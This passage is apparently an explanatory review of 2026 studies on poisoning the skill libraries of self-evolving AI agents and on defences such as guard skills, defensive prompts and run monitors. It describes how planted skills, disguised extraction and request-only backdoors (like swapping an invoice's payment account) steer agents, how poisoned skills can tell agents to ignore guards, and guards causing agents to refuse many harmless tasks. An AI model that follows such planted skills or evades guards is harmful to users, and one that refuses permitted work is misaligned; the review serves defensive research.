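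In a hypothetical case, a request for a convincing account-security notice could match a stored phishing skill. If the researchers had used openly harmful requests, the model might have refused them regardless of what was in its library, and the test would have shown little about the skills.

The benchmark has 800 of these follow-up requests. The researchers sorted the answers into explicit refusals, harmful answers that gave usable help, and safe answers that did neither. All three agents ran GPT-4o-mini, and the attacked agents had been through the full three-stage attack:

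| Agent | Condition | Refused | Safe answer | Harmful answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoSkill | Clean | 20.0% | 73.5% | 6.5% |
| AutoSkill | Attacked | 17.2% | 63.5% | 19.2% |
| Voyager | Clean | 19.2% | 75.2% | 5.5% |
| Voyager | Attacked | 33.1% | 34.4% | 32.5% |
| ExpeL | Clean | 16.2% | 75.0% | 8.8% |
| ExpeL | Attacked | 51.0% | 33.8% | 15.2% |

The share of harmful answers roughly tripled for AutoSkill, rose almost sixfold for Voyager and nearly doubled for ExpeL. ExpeL's refusals also tripled. One likely reason is that the stored skill leads the model to interpret an ambiguous request as harmful, and the model then either follows the skill or refuses. A user with an innocent purpose gets a worse answer either way.

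The effect depended on the subject. The share of AutoSkill's answers that were harmful rose from 7% to 31% for cybercrime but fell from 10% to 9% for discrimination and hate.

These rates don't predict how often a poisoned library would affect everyday use, because the researchers chose follow-ups that resembled the stored skills. The Voyager test may also not reflect the system as designed, because Voyager's usual check runs inside Minecraft and can't assess a conversation about fraud.

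The study also did not compare these agents with agents that had learned harmless skills on the same subjects. In the earlier tests of ordinary skills, a well-matched skill raised the rate of unsafe actions by about 10 percentage points. AutoSkill's rate of harmful answers rose by 12.7 points, so some of that increase might come from having a relevant skill, whether or not it is harmful.

GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and the attack may have had little effect on the newer GPT-5.4. With GPT-5.4 as both attacker and target, the attacked AutoSkill agent gave harmful answers to 6.5% of follow-ups. Kim and colleagues don't report how GPT-5.4 did without the attack, but unattacked agents running five other models gave harmful answers to between 6.5% and 7.9% of follow-ups.

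How often an attack planted skills was also a poor predictor of later harm. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave harmful answers to 29.6% of follow-ups after GPT-4o-mini's attack, which rarely planted skills, and to 15.6% after its own attack, which usually did.

An attacker who wants one harmful answer immediately would do better with a jailbreak. PAIR, in which one model repeatedly rewrites a request to get past another's refusals, produced harmful answers for 33.6% of the same requests, compared with 19.2% for the planted skills. But PAIR could revise each request up to four times, while a stored skill works on later requests without further effort.

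### Two defensive prompts

Kim and colleagues tried adding two instructions to the attacked agents' system prompts. One tells the model to treat retrieved skills as untrusted and check them before use. The other tells it to ignore any skill that conflicts with safety policies, system instructions or the user's intent. Each cell gives the share of harmful answers, followed by the share of refusals:

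| Agent | Attacked, no defence | Check skills | Ignore conflicting skills | Both | Clean, no defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoSkill | 19.2% / 17.2% | 9.2% / 22.4% | 11.0% / 19.1% | 8.4% / 24.5% | 6.5% / 20.0% |
| Voyager | 32.5% / 33.1% | 7.8% / 63.5% | 10.1% / 59.1% | 5.2% / 62.9% | 5.5% / 19.2% |
| ExpeL | 15.2% / 51.0% | 11.5% / 53.1% | 9.6% / 55.1% | 10.2% / 53.6% | 8.8% / 16.2% |

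Together, the two prompts removed most of the added harm in AutoSkill, with a modest increase in refusals. They reduced Voyager's harmful answers to the clean agent's level, but Voyager then refused almost two-thirds of requests, over three times as many as the clean agent. Kim and colleagues did not test the prompts on clean agents, so it's unclear how many of these refusals depend on the harmful skills.

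The prompts leave the harmful skills in the library, so the original problem returns if a developer removes the prompts or another agent loads the same library without them.

### How extraction can hide a skill's purpose

*SkillJack*, also from August 2026, tests whether turning a record of an agent's work into a skill makes an attack harder to recognise. It uses 150 records. In 65, the agent takes a harmful action that the record presents as legitimate work, such as a backup or error recovery. Another 65 describe similar actions in openly malicious language, and 20 are harmless.

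Two systems turned these records into skills. SkillX splits a record into several small skills, while Anything2Skill compiles documents and logs into longer ones. DeepSeek-v4-flash did both the extraction and the judging.

When a model writes a skill, it condenses the record, leaves out details specific to one task and gives the procedure a general name. This can remove clues to the procedure's purpose. In one of the study's cases, an agent reads a user's entire music library and sends it to an outside address. SkillX turned this into two skills, one for fetching the songs and one for emailing song details as a backup. The second skill still contains the harmful step, but it now looks routine.

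The judge flagged 98.5% of the disguised records but only 11.4% of the skills that SkillX made from them. This comparison exaggerates the loss of detection, because the 65 records became 264 skills, about four per record, and some of those skills may do only the harmless part of the job. If one skill in four contained the harmful action, even a perfect judge would flag only about 25% of them.

Anything2Skill gives a cleaner comparison because it made roughly one skill per record. The judge flagged all the disguised records but only 44.4% of the resulting skills. Extraction also stopped some attacks. In this test, Anything2Skill produced skills from 41.5% of the disguised records and from none of the openly malicious ones.

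Harmless-sounding names account for part of the effect. The judge flagged 36.7% of 30 SkillX skills when the researchers showed it only their contents, but 10.0% when they included the names and documentation. A reviewer could therefore catch more of these skills by checking the contents separately from the description.

### What the routing tests measured

*SkillJack* reports attack success rates of 56.2% for SkillX (18 of 32 tasks) and 89.2% for Anything2Skill (58 of 65). A task counted as a success when the system retrieved a skill that the study's detectors classed as a policy violation, whether or not the agent carried it out. The paper describes the figures as "not live-compromise rates".

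In a small additional check, the researchers had the model write code for four of the attack tasks. The code for three of them contained a dangerous command, but the researchers did not run it against live services.

The poisoned skills also had few others to outrank. They made up 305 of the 356 skills in the SkillX library, and Anything2Skill generated all 30 skills in its library from the attack records. Anything2Skill's search returned a malicious skill for 95.0% of harmless tasks, a higher rate than for the tasks the attack targeted. CORSA's skills, by comparison, had to outrank 2,000 benign ones.

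In the routing test, a retrieved skill counts as a success only if the detectors recognise it as harmful, so one that evades them counts as a failure. We therefore can't combine the stealth and routing results, 11.4% and 56.2%, to conclude that undetected skills reach more than half of tasks.

### Why deleting the record leaves the skill

After an attack, an operator might delete the manipulated records. The skill usually survives because it is a separate file with its own copy of the procedure. *SkillJack* tested this on 25 tasks:

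| What the agent had | Tasks that triggered the attack |
| --- | --- |
| The poisoned record in its context | 17 (68%) |
| The skills made from the records | 10 (40%) |
| The same skills, after deletion of the records | 8 (32%) |

The reported persistence of 80% is 8 tasks out of 10. Deleting the records doesn't alter or remove the skills, so the two lost tasks probably reflect ordinary variation between runs. The original record was more effective than the skills while it remained, but deleting it would have ended that form of the attack.

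An operator can clean up properly only if they know which skills came from which records. Deleting a skill that combines lessons from many records also removes useful knowledge, so the operator may have to rebuild the skill from the records that remain.

The harmful behaviour might return after the skill is removed. Chen and colleagues point out that an agent using a poisoned skill produces new records of the same behaviour, which can look like independent evidence that it works. They did not test this, since their experiments stopped after one round of learning.

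### An attacker who can only send requests

Writing fake records requires access that most users don't have. In *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning*, Luo, Wang and Shu (2026) assume an attacker with an ordinary user's access. The attacker can send requests and read the answers, but can't see or edit the skill, change the agent's records, or choose which records the system learns from.

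The attacker wants the agent to learn a backdoor, a hidden rule that takes effect only when a particular trigger is present. In the paper's example, an agent that edits invoices completes the requested change but also replaces the payment account with the attacker's. Across several different tasks, the attacker's requests lead the agent to perform the extra action and state the rule behind it. The learning system then treats the rule as a general lesson.

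In the experiments, the trigger was a label in the task's details or a worksheet with a particular name. The extra action was harmless, such as adding a line to the answer or writing a code in a cell. An attacker must still get the trigger into the victim's task, but a supplier who sends spreadsheets to the victim's company could do that easily.

Luo and colleagues tested two learning systems, SkillOpt and Trace2Skill, on two kinds of question answering and on spreadsheet editing. Each system learned from 40 records, half of them from the attacker's requests. The attack counted as a success only if the agent also completed the user's task correctly. These are the average success rates on new tasks that contained the trigger:

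| Model | SkillOpt | Trace2Skill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 45.6% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 66.7% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.6% | 46.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.0% | 70.6% |

The agent's ability to do the task was often the main limit on the attack's success. With GPT-5.5 and SkillOpt, the agent completed 71.7% of the triggered tasks correctly and also performed the attacker's action in nearly all of those.

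According to the paper's abstract, the attack matches or even surpasses direct editing of the skill file. But with the Qwen model, direct editing succeeded 51.7% of the time on average, slightly more than the request-only attack on either system. The request-only attack still came close, which is notable because it has no access to the file.

With the Qwen model, accuracy on tasks without the trigger was 3 to 5 points lower than after harmless learning, a difference an operator might not notice. The reported measures don't show how often the agent performed the extra action when the trigger was absent. The model might also have been less willing to perform a harmful action than to add a line of text.

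On SkillOpt, the attack had a 39.4% success rate when only 5 of the 40 records contained the trigger. It also persisted through later learning, with a success rate between 42.2% and 46.7% after one to five further rounds of harmless updates. Using safety-trained versions of two open models lowered the success rate from 53.9% to 43.3% for the smaller model but raised it from 47.8% to 51.7% for the larger one.

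### How much bad experience an agent needs

Chen and colleagues let the attacker write records directly and measured whether the harmful behaviour appeared in the finished skill. When 3 of 30 records came from the attacker, the behaviour appeared in 546 of 600 trials on SkillClaw (91.0%) and 369 of 600 on Trace2Skill (61.5%). They did not run the resulting skills, so these rates cover only the P(learned) term.

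Repetition mattered more than the attacker's share of the records. In a smaller SkillClaw test, one bad record among 30 succeeded in 5 of 25 trials, two succeeded in 21 and three in all 25. Three bad records among 100 still succeeded in 22 of 25. A learning system should ignore a single odd event and keep a recurring pattern, and an attacker can exploit this by repeating a behaviour.

*SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) had much less success with these attacks in a small test. It tried Chen and colleagues' method and the *SkillJack* method on AutoSkill and Trace2Skill, with only nine trials for each combination. In the 36 trials, the systems rejected the behaviour 24 times, stored part of it 9 times and stored all of it 3 times. Chen and colleagues' method failed in all nine Trace2Skill trials, compared with a 61.5% success rate in the original study. However, the same two methods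 sometimes succeeded over 80% of the time in *SkillPoison*'s larger experiments, so the results seem to depend heavily on the task and the behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues designed an attack that uses only genuine successes. The attacker selects records in which a certain rule gave the right answer and attaches notes crediting the rule. The agent then applies the rule where it doesn't belong. In a hypothetical example, an agent that has only seen spreadsheets with a title in the first row might learn to delete the first row of every spreadsheet.

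This attack cut Trace2Skill's accuracy from 78.6% to 3.8% and AutoSkill's from 80.0% to 57.6% on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Trace2Skill loads its skill for every task, while AutoSkill must first retrieve it, which may explain some of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because the attack worked about equally well on both systems in another language test. The attack causes wrong answers rather than theft or sabotage, but scanning the records for malicious content won't detect it because they contain none.

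A system could instead check where the evidence for a new lesson comes from. Chen and colleagues tried a rule that accepts a lesson only if it has support from at least three users and three distinct groups of records, with none supplying the majority. The rule blocked all 25 attacks that came from a single group. It also accepted the one harmless lesson they tried, but one lesson is too few to estimate how many good lessons the rule would reject. An attacker with several accounts could imitate independent users. The rule also wouldn't suit an agent like AutoSkill, which learns each user's skills from that user alone.

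## Guard skills and other checks after retrieval

Checking where a lesson comes from can keep a harmful skill out of a library. If one gets in and the agent loads it, one option for stopping the agent from following it is a guard skill, which contains safety instructions for the agent to follow while it uses other skills. A user can install a guard skill without changing the agent's software or retraining its model.

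Guard skills can prevent many attacks when the agent reads them. But an agent that picks skills by relevance to the task seldom picks a guard, and one that always reads a guard may refuse harmless work.

### An optional guard and one that always loads

*OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) collected 263 risky skills from two public registries and paired each with an ordinary task. Of these skills, 139 are obviously malicious, such as a server-monitoring skill that also includes instructions to collect login keys and send them out. The other 124 do things that some users might have approved, such as sending internal documents to an outside service.

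The agents worked in a sandbox with simulated external services. An attack counted as a success if the agent attempted the risky action, even if the sandbox blocked it. The safest of 15 combinations of model and agent program attempted the risky action in 17.1% of tasks.

Liu and colleagues then wrote a guard skill and tested it on four models. In one setup, they placed the guard among the installed skills and let the agent decide whether to read it. In the other, the agent always loaded the guard before using the risky skill. The table shows attack success rates:

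| Model | No guard | Agent decides | Guard always loaded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 39.2% | 35.0% | 28.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.7% | 43.0% | 22.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.5% | 16.3% | 7.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32.3% | 29.7% | 14.4% |
| Average | 33.9% | 31.0% | 18.1% |

The optional guard lowered the average attack success rate by only 3 points, while loading it every time lowered the rate by 16. With Gemini, the optional guard reduced the number of successful attacks from 115 to 113. Each task ran once, so a difference that small could be chance, though the rate fell for all four models.

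The share of tasks in which the agent warned the user about the risk followed the same pattern. It averaged 45% without the guard, 53% when the agent decided whether to load it, and 81% when the guard always loaded.

These gains were measured with a simpler defence already in place. In every run, a short system prompt told the agent to put the user's goal ahead of a skill's instructions and not to treat skills as trusted authorities.

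The guard would probably do worse against unfamiliar attacks, because the researchers wrote it from the same list of seven attack types they used to build the benchmark.

### Why agents leave the guard unread

A user who asks for a monitoring setup doesn't mention security, so the monitoring skill's description looks relevant and the guard skill's doesn't. The agent has a reason to open the guard skill only if it already suspects a problem, but the guard skill is meant to help it notice problems.

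Liu and colleagues don't report how often agents opened the optional guard. If the guard helps equally whenever an agent reads it, the average fall of 3 points instead of 16 suggests that agents read it in roughly a fifth of the cases where it would have helped.

The problem would probably be worse in a large library. Liu and colleagues' prompts usually named the risky skill, so the agent didn't have to search for it. With a router, the guard would have to rank near the top for every request, while a poisoned skill only has to match the requests it targets. If the request were to transcribe an interview, the router would return transcription skills instead of a guard whose text is about credentials and permissions. A guard therefore needs to be loaded by a method that doesn't depend on its similarity to the task.

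### The cost of always loading it

Liu and colleagues also gave the agents 40 tasks with harmless skills and measured over-defence, the share of these tasks that the agents needlessly blocked or refused. Over-defence averaged 1.88% when the agents decided whether to read the guard and 22.50% when the guard always loaded.

Claude Haiku 4.5 accounts for most of the higher average. It refused 24 of the 40 tasks, while the other three models refused 2, 3 and 7. Without Haiku, the average refusal rate is 10%.

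Haiku also had the lowest attack success rate, but an agent can achieve that just by refusing a lot. The next table compares each model's result with what would happen if it refused tasks at random, at the same rate as it refused the harmless ones:

| Model | Harmless tasks refused, guard always loaded | Attack success expected from random refusal | Measured attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
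| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 7.5% | 36.2% | 28.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.0% | 41.5% | 22.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60.0% | 8.2% | 7.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.5% | 26.7% | 14.4% |

The guard did only slightly better than random refusal for Haiku. It did much better for the other three models, so it seems to have helped those three tell risky skills from harmless ones. Gemini gained the most and refused the fewest harmless tasks.

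When risky skills are rare, even a moderate refusal rate can block many harmless tasks for each harmful run prevented. Suppose agents use skills for 10,000 tasks and 1% of those skills are risky. At the average rates, always loading the guard would prevent about 16 harmful runs and block about 2,200 harmless tasks. A user might accept that for an agent with access to a company's payment system, but probably not for one that formats documents.

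### Telling the agent to consult the guard

*Defense-as-Skill* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) deals with the selection problem by adding an instruction to the user's task that tells the agent to call a guard skill, SkillSonar, before doing anything else and to follow the guard's decisions from then on.

SkillSonar has the agent compare each sensitive action with what the user asked for. The agent can take routine actions, must narrow or justify riskier ones, and should ask the user before actions such as changing an external account. It should block any action that is clearly outside the task and find a safer way to finish the work.

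An attacking model built the test set by repeatedly editing harmless skills until an agent carried out the planned harm. This produced 206 working attacks in six families. The researchers used 95 of them to improve the guard by having a model rewrite it in response to its failures. They tested the final version on 52 other attacks from the same families and on 59 from two families they had held back.

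These are the results in Claude Code. Each cell gives the result without the guard, then with it. The last column is a quality score from 0 to 1 on harmless tasks:

| Model | Attack success, familiar families | Attack success, held-back families | Score on harmless tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5 | 48.2% / 10.4% | 60.6% / 11.5% | 0.815 / 0.817 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% / 9.6% | 70.7% / 25.4% | 0.827 / 0.836 |
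| GPT-5.4 | 58.8% / 1.9% | 55.9% / 3.4% | 0.793 / 0.724 |

Most of the protection comes from the instruction to use the guard. When Yang and colleagues left out that instruction and let GLM-5 decide, attacks succeeded 40.0% of the time for familiar attack families and 58.2% for held-back ones, not far below the rates with no guard. This agrees well with the *OpenSkillRisk* result, even though the guards, attacks and models differ.

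Putting the same safety text in the system prompt was much less effective, with success rates of 35.3% and 43.7%. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the way a skill divides its policy into modules. Another possible reason is that calling the guard first makes the agent read the policy just before it acts.

The guard was weaker elsewhere. In OpenClaw, 23% to 27% of attacks still succeeded with the two models tested. On SkillSafetyBench, a benchmark by another team, 52.9% succeeded. The agent program also doesn't enforce the instruction, so the agent can still skip the guard or misapply it.

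Haiku's score on harmless tasks didn't fall with SkillSonar, although Haiku refused 60% of harmless tasks with Liu and colleagues' guard. SkillSonar may be better written, since its designers also selected for useful work. But the harmless tasks in the SkillSonar test came with no added skill, so they don't show whether SkillSonar would block a legitimate skill that needs to upload a file or use a password. Liu and colleagues' 40 tasks test that better.

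The guard also makes the agent worse at the user's task during attacks, whereas a good defence would block the harm and still finish the task. With the guard, GPT-5.4's score on the user's task fell from 0.731 to 0.533 for the familiar families and from 0.766 to 0.528 for the others.

Yang and colleagues also tested a Claude Code setting that requires confirmation before the agent edits files or uses tools. Unlike SkillSonar, this setting doesn't depend on the model's compliance. With GLM-5, it cut attack success to 12.2% and 7.3%. But the score on the user's task in the familiar families fell from 0.811 to 0.650, compared with 0.779 for SkillSonar. When the researchers exempted seven common types of command from confirmation, the task score recovered, but attacks succeeded about as often as with no defence.

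### Letting a search choose the safety skills

Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *BraveGuard*, ran a small exploratory test of safety skills with OpenClaw. They used AgentHazard, a benchmark of computer tasks in which steps that each look reasonable can add up to harm. One version of the agent had a fixed safety skill from ClawHub for running commands safely. Another used a system called AutoSkills, which retrieves skills and adds them to the context while the agent works. The table shows how often attacks succeeded:

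| Model and tasks | No added skill | Fixed safety skill | Automatically retrieved skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2, hardest subset | 89.7% | 85.5% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, all tasks | 79.0% | 77.6% | 82.0% |

Retrieved skills helped slightly in one test and hurt slightly in the other. Feng and colleagues suggest that a retrieved skill may be too broad for the risk, or may make the agent more capable without making it safer. The second explanation fits the earlier finding that ordinary skills can raise the rate of unsafe actions.

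The fixed skill also did little, so retrieval wasn't the only problem. A skill about running commands safely helps little when the harm comes from a series of commands that each look safe. The models and task sets also changed together, so either could have caused the different results.

Feng and colleagues' work is mostly about a separate model they trained to judge an agent's whole run. With GPT-5.5 as the agent, three versions of this monitor classified an average of 82.4% of runs correctly, compared with 38.8% for existing guard models. It still raised many false alarms. One version's scores imply that it caught 178 of 195 unsafe runs but also flagged 26 of 68 safe ones. The false-alarm rate could be quite different in everyday work, because these runs all came from a benchmark of harmful behaviour.

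### Storing safety conditions with each skill

If the agent doesn't look for a separate guard, a developer could attach the safety rules to the skills it does retrieve. Chen, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLHARNESS*, do this for agents that operate websites and desktop programs and learn skills from their own work. (This is a different team from the Chen and colleagues who studied poisoned experience in SkillClaw and Trace2Skill.)

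Each learned skill includes methods that worked, lessons from failures, and "risk guards", which are conditions that must hold before the agent uses the skill. For example, a skill that submits a form may require the agent to check that the user has consented.

The retrieval step matches skills to the task but doesn't check whether they are safe. Each retrieved skill comes with conditions for its use. The planner, the model that chooses the agent's next step, compares these conditions with what is on the screen. If they don't hold, the planner sets aside the stored actions and works out the step from scratch. Because the conditions come with the skill, the agent sees them even if it hasn't detected a problem.

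A model also writes the conditions. During learning, the planner records possible violations of a safety policy, and after each run a model turns those records into conditions. This depends on the planner detecting the violations and on somebody having supplied a good policy, without which the system stores no conditions.

The policies in the tests matched the attacks unusually closely. For WASP, a benchmark that tests whether hidden instructions on web pages can misdirect an agent, GPT-5.4 extracted the policy from the benchmark's own paper and the researchers reviewed it. This policy forbids specific actions, such as deleting a project or changing a user's email address. The researchers gave the competing methods the same policies, so the comparison is fair, but a real operator wouldn't have such a close description of the attacks in advance.

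In the researchers' review of skills learned on another benchmark, ST-WebAgentBench, 1 of SkillHarness's 46 skills (2.2%) broke a safety rule, compared with 17 of 39 (43.6%) for SkillWeaver and 12 of 16 (75.0%) for ASI, two earlier learning methods. The paper's headline 57.1% reduction is the average gap, in percentage points, between SkillHarness and the other two.

On WASP, attacks succeeded in 1.2% of cases with SkillHarness, 9.5% with SkillWeaver and 16.7% with no learned skills. SkillHarness also completed 79.8% of tasks, compared with 57.1% for the agent without skills. When Chen and colleagues removed the stored conditions and lessons, attack success rose from 1.2% to 10.8%. They removed several kinds of information together, so this result doesn't show how much the risk guards contributed.

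The ST-WebAgentBench results are less clear about safety during use. SkillHarness completed 33.2% of all tasks, and 26.4% without breaking a policy, so about a fifth of its completed tasks involved a violation. The agent without skills completed 15.3%, and 11.5% without a violation, so its share was about a quarter. SkillHarness therefore completed more tasks without a violation mainly because it completed more tasks overall.

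The planner's judgement also depends on the model. With MAI-UI-8B, a small open model, 31.8% of WASP attacks succeeded despite the stored conditions.

SkillHarness's conditions come from the agent's own experience, so a skill downloaded from a registry wouldn't have any. If publishers could write the conditions, a malicious one could write conditions that always hold.

### What each check can see

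Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize some internal notes, and the agent loads a skill that uploads the notes to an outside server. Whether the upload is harmful depends on what the user has approved. The skill's text can't show that, so filters that run before a skill is selected can miss the harm.

A check that also considers the user's task has a better chance, because the user didn't ask for an upload. Such cases are still hard. Across the 15 combinations that Liu and colleagues tested without the guard, agents attempted the risky action in 22.0% of tasks with obviously malicious skills and 35.6% of tasks where the risk depended on context.

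| Check | What it can use | What it can miss | Cost to harmless work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues' guard | The skill's text, the user's task and the agent's plans | Everything, if the agent doesn't read the guard; otherwise, risks that look like part of the job | 1.88% of tasks refused when optional, 22.50% when always loaded |
| SkillSonar | The user's task, the loaded skill and each proposed action | Harm inside a script that the agent runs without reading | Task score between 0.009 higher and 0.069 lower |
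| SkillHarness | Stored conditions, the task and the current screen | Risks that the policy or the learning runs didn't cover | No direct measure of refusals; task completion rose |
| Feng and colleagues' monitor | The whole run | Harm done before it gives a verdict | 26 of 68 safe runs flagged in one test |

If the upload is inside a script, the agent may propose only to run that script. A check on proposed actions would then have to read the script to find the upload. It could also miss an attack that spreads the harm over several ordinary-looking actions. A monitor that reads the whole run can connect those actions, but by then the agent may already have uploaded the notes.

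SkillSonar checks whether an action serves the user's task, so it isn't designed for cases where the task itself is harmful. The separate action checker tested earlier with ordinary skills helped in those cases, but it also made the agent somewhat worse at handling harmless requests.

Skills that change the agent's rules are a particular problem for guard skills. In Liu and colleagues' tests without the guard, these attacks succeeded 49.7% of the time on average, and agents warned the user in only 19.0% of cases. A guard skill and a poisoned skill are both instructions in the same context, so the poisoned skill can include an instruction to ignore the guard. The defensive prompts for self-evolving agents have the same weakness. A confirmation step enforced by the agent program is harder for a poisoned skill to bypass.

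### Attackers who adapt to the guard

A guard skill is a text file, and an attacker who can download it can test poisoned skills against it in private. Of these four studies, only the one by Yang and colleagues reports a test against an attacker that adapted to a defence. They let their attacking model revise its skills against the finished version of SkillSonar. After three rounds of revision, 22.9% of attacks succeeded with the guard, compared with 45.1% without it.

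The guard still stopped about half of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, compared with about four-fifths in the main test with GLM-5. Three rounds is little effort for an attacker who hopes to reach thousands of users, and a more patient one might do better.
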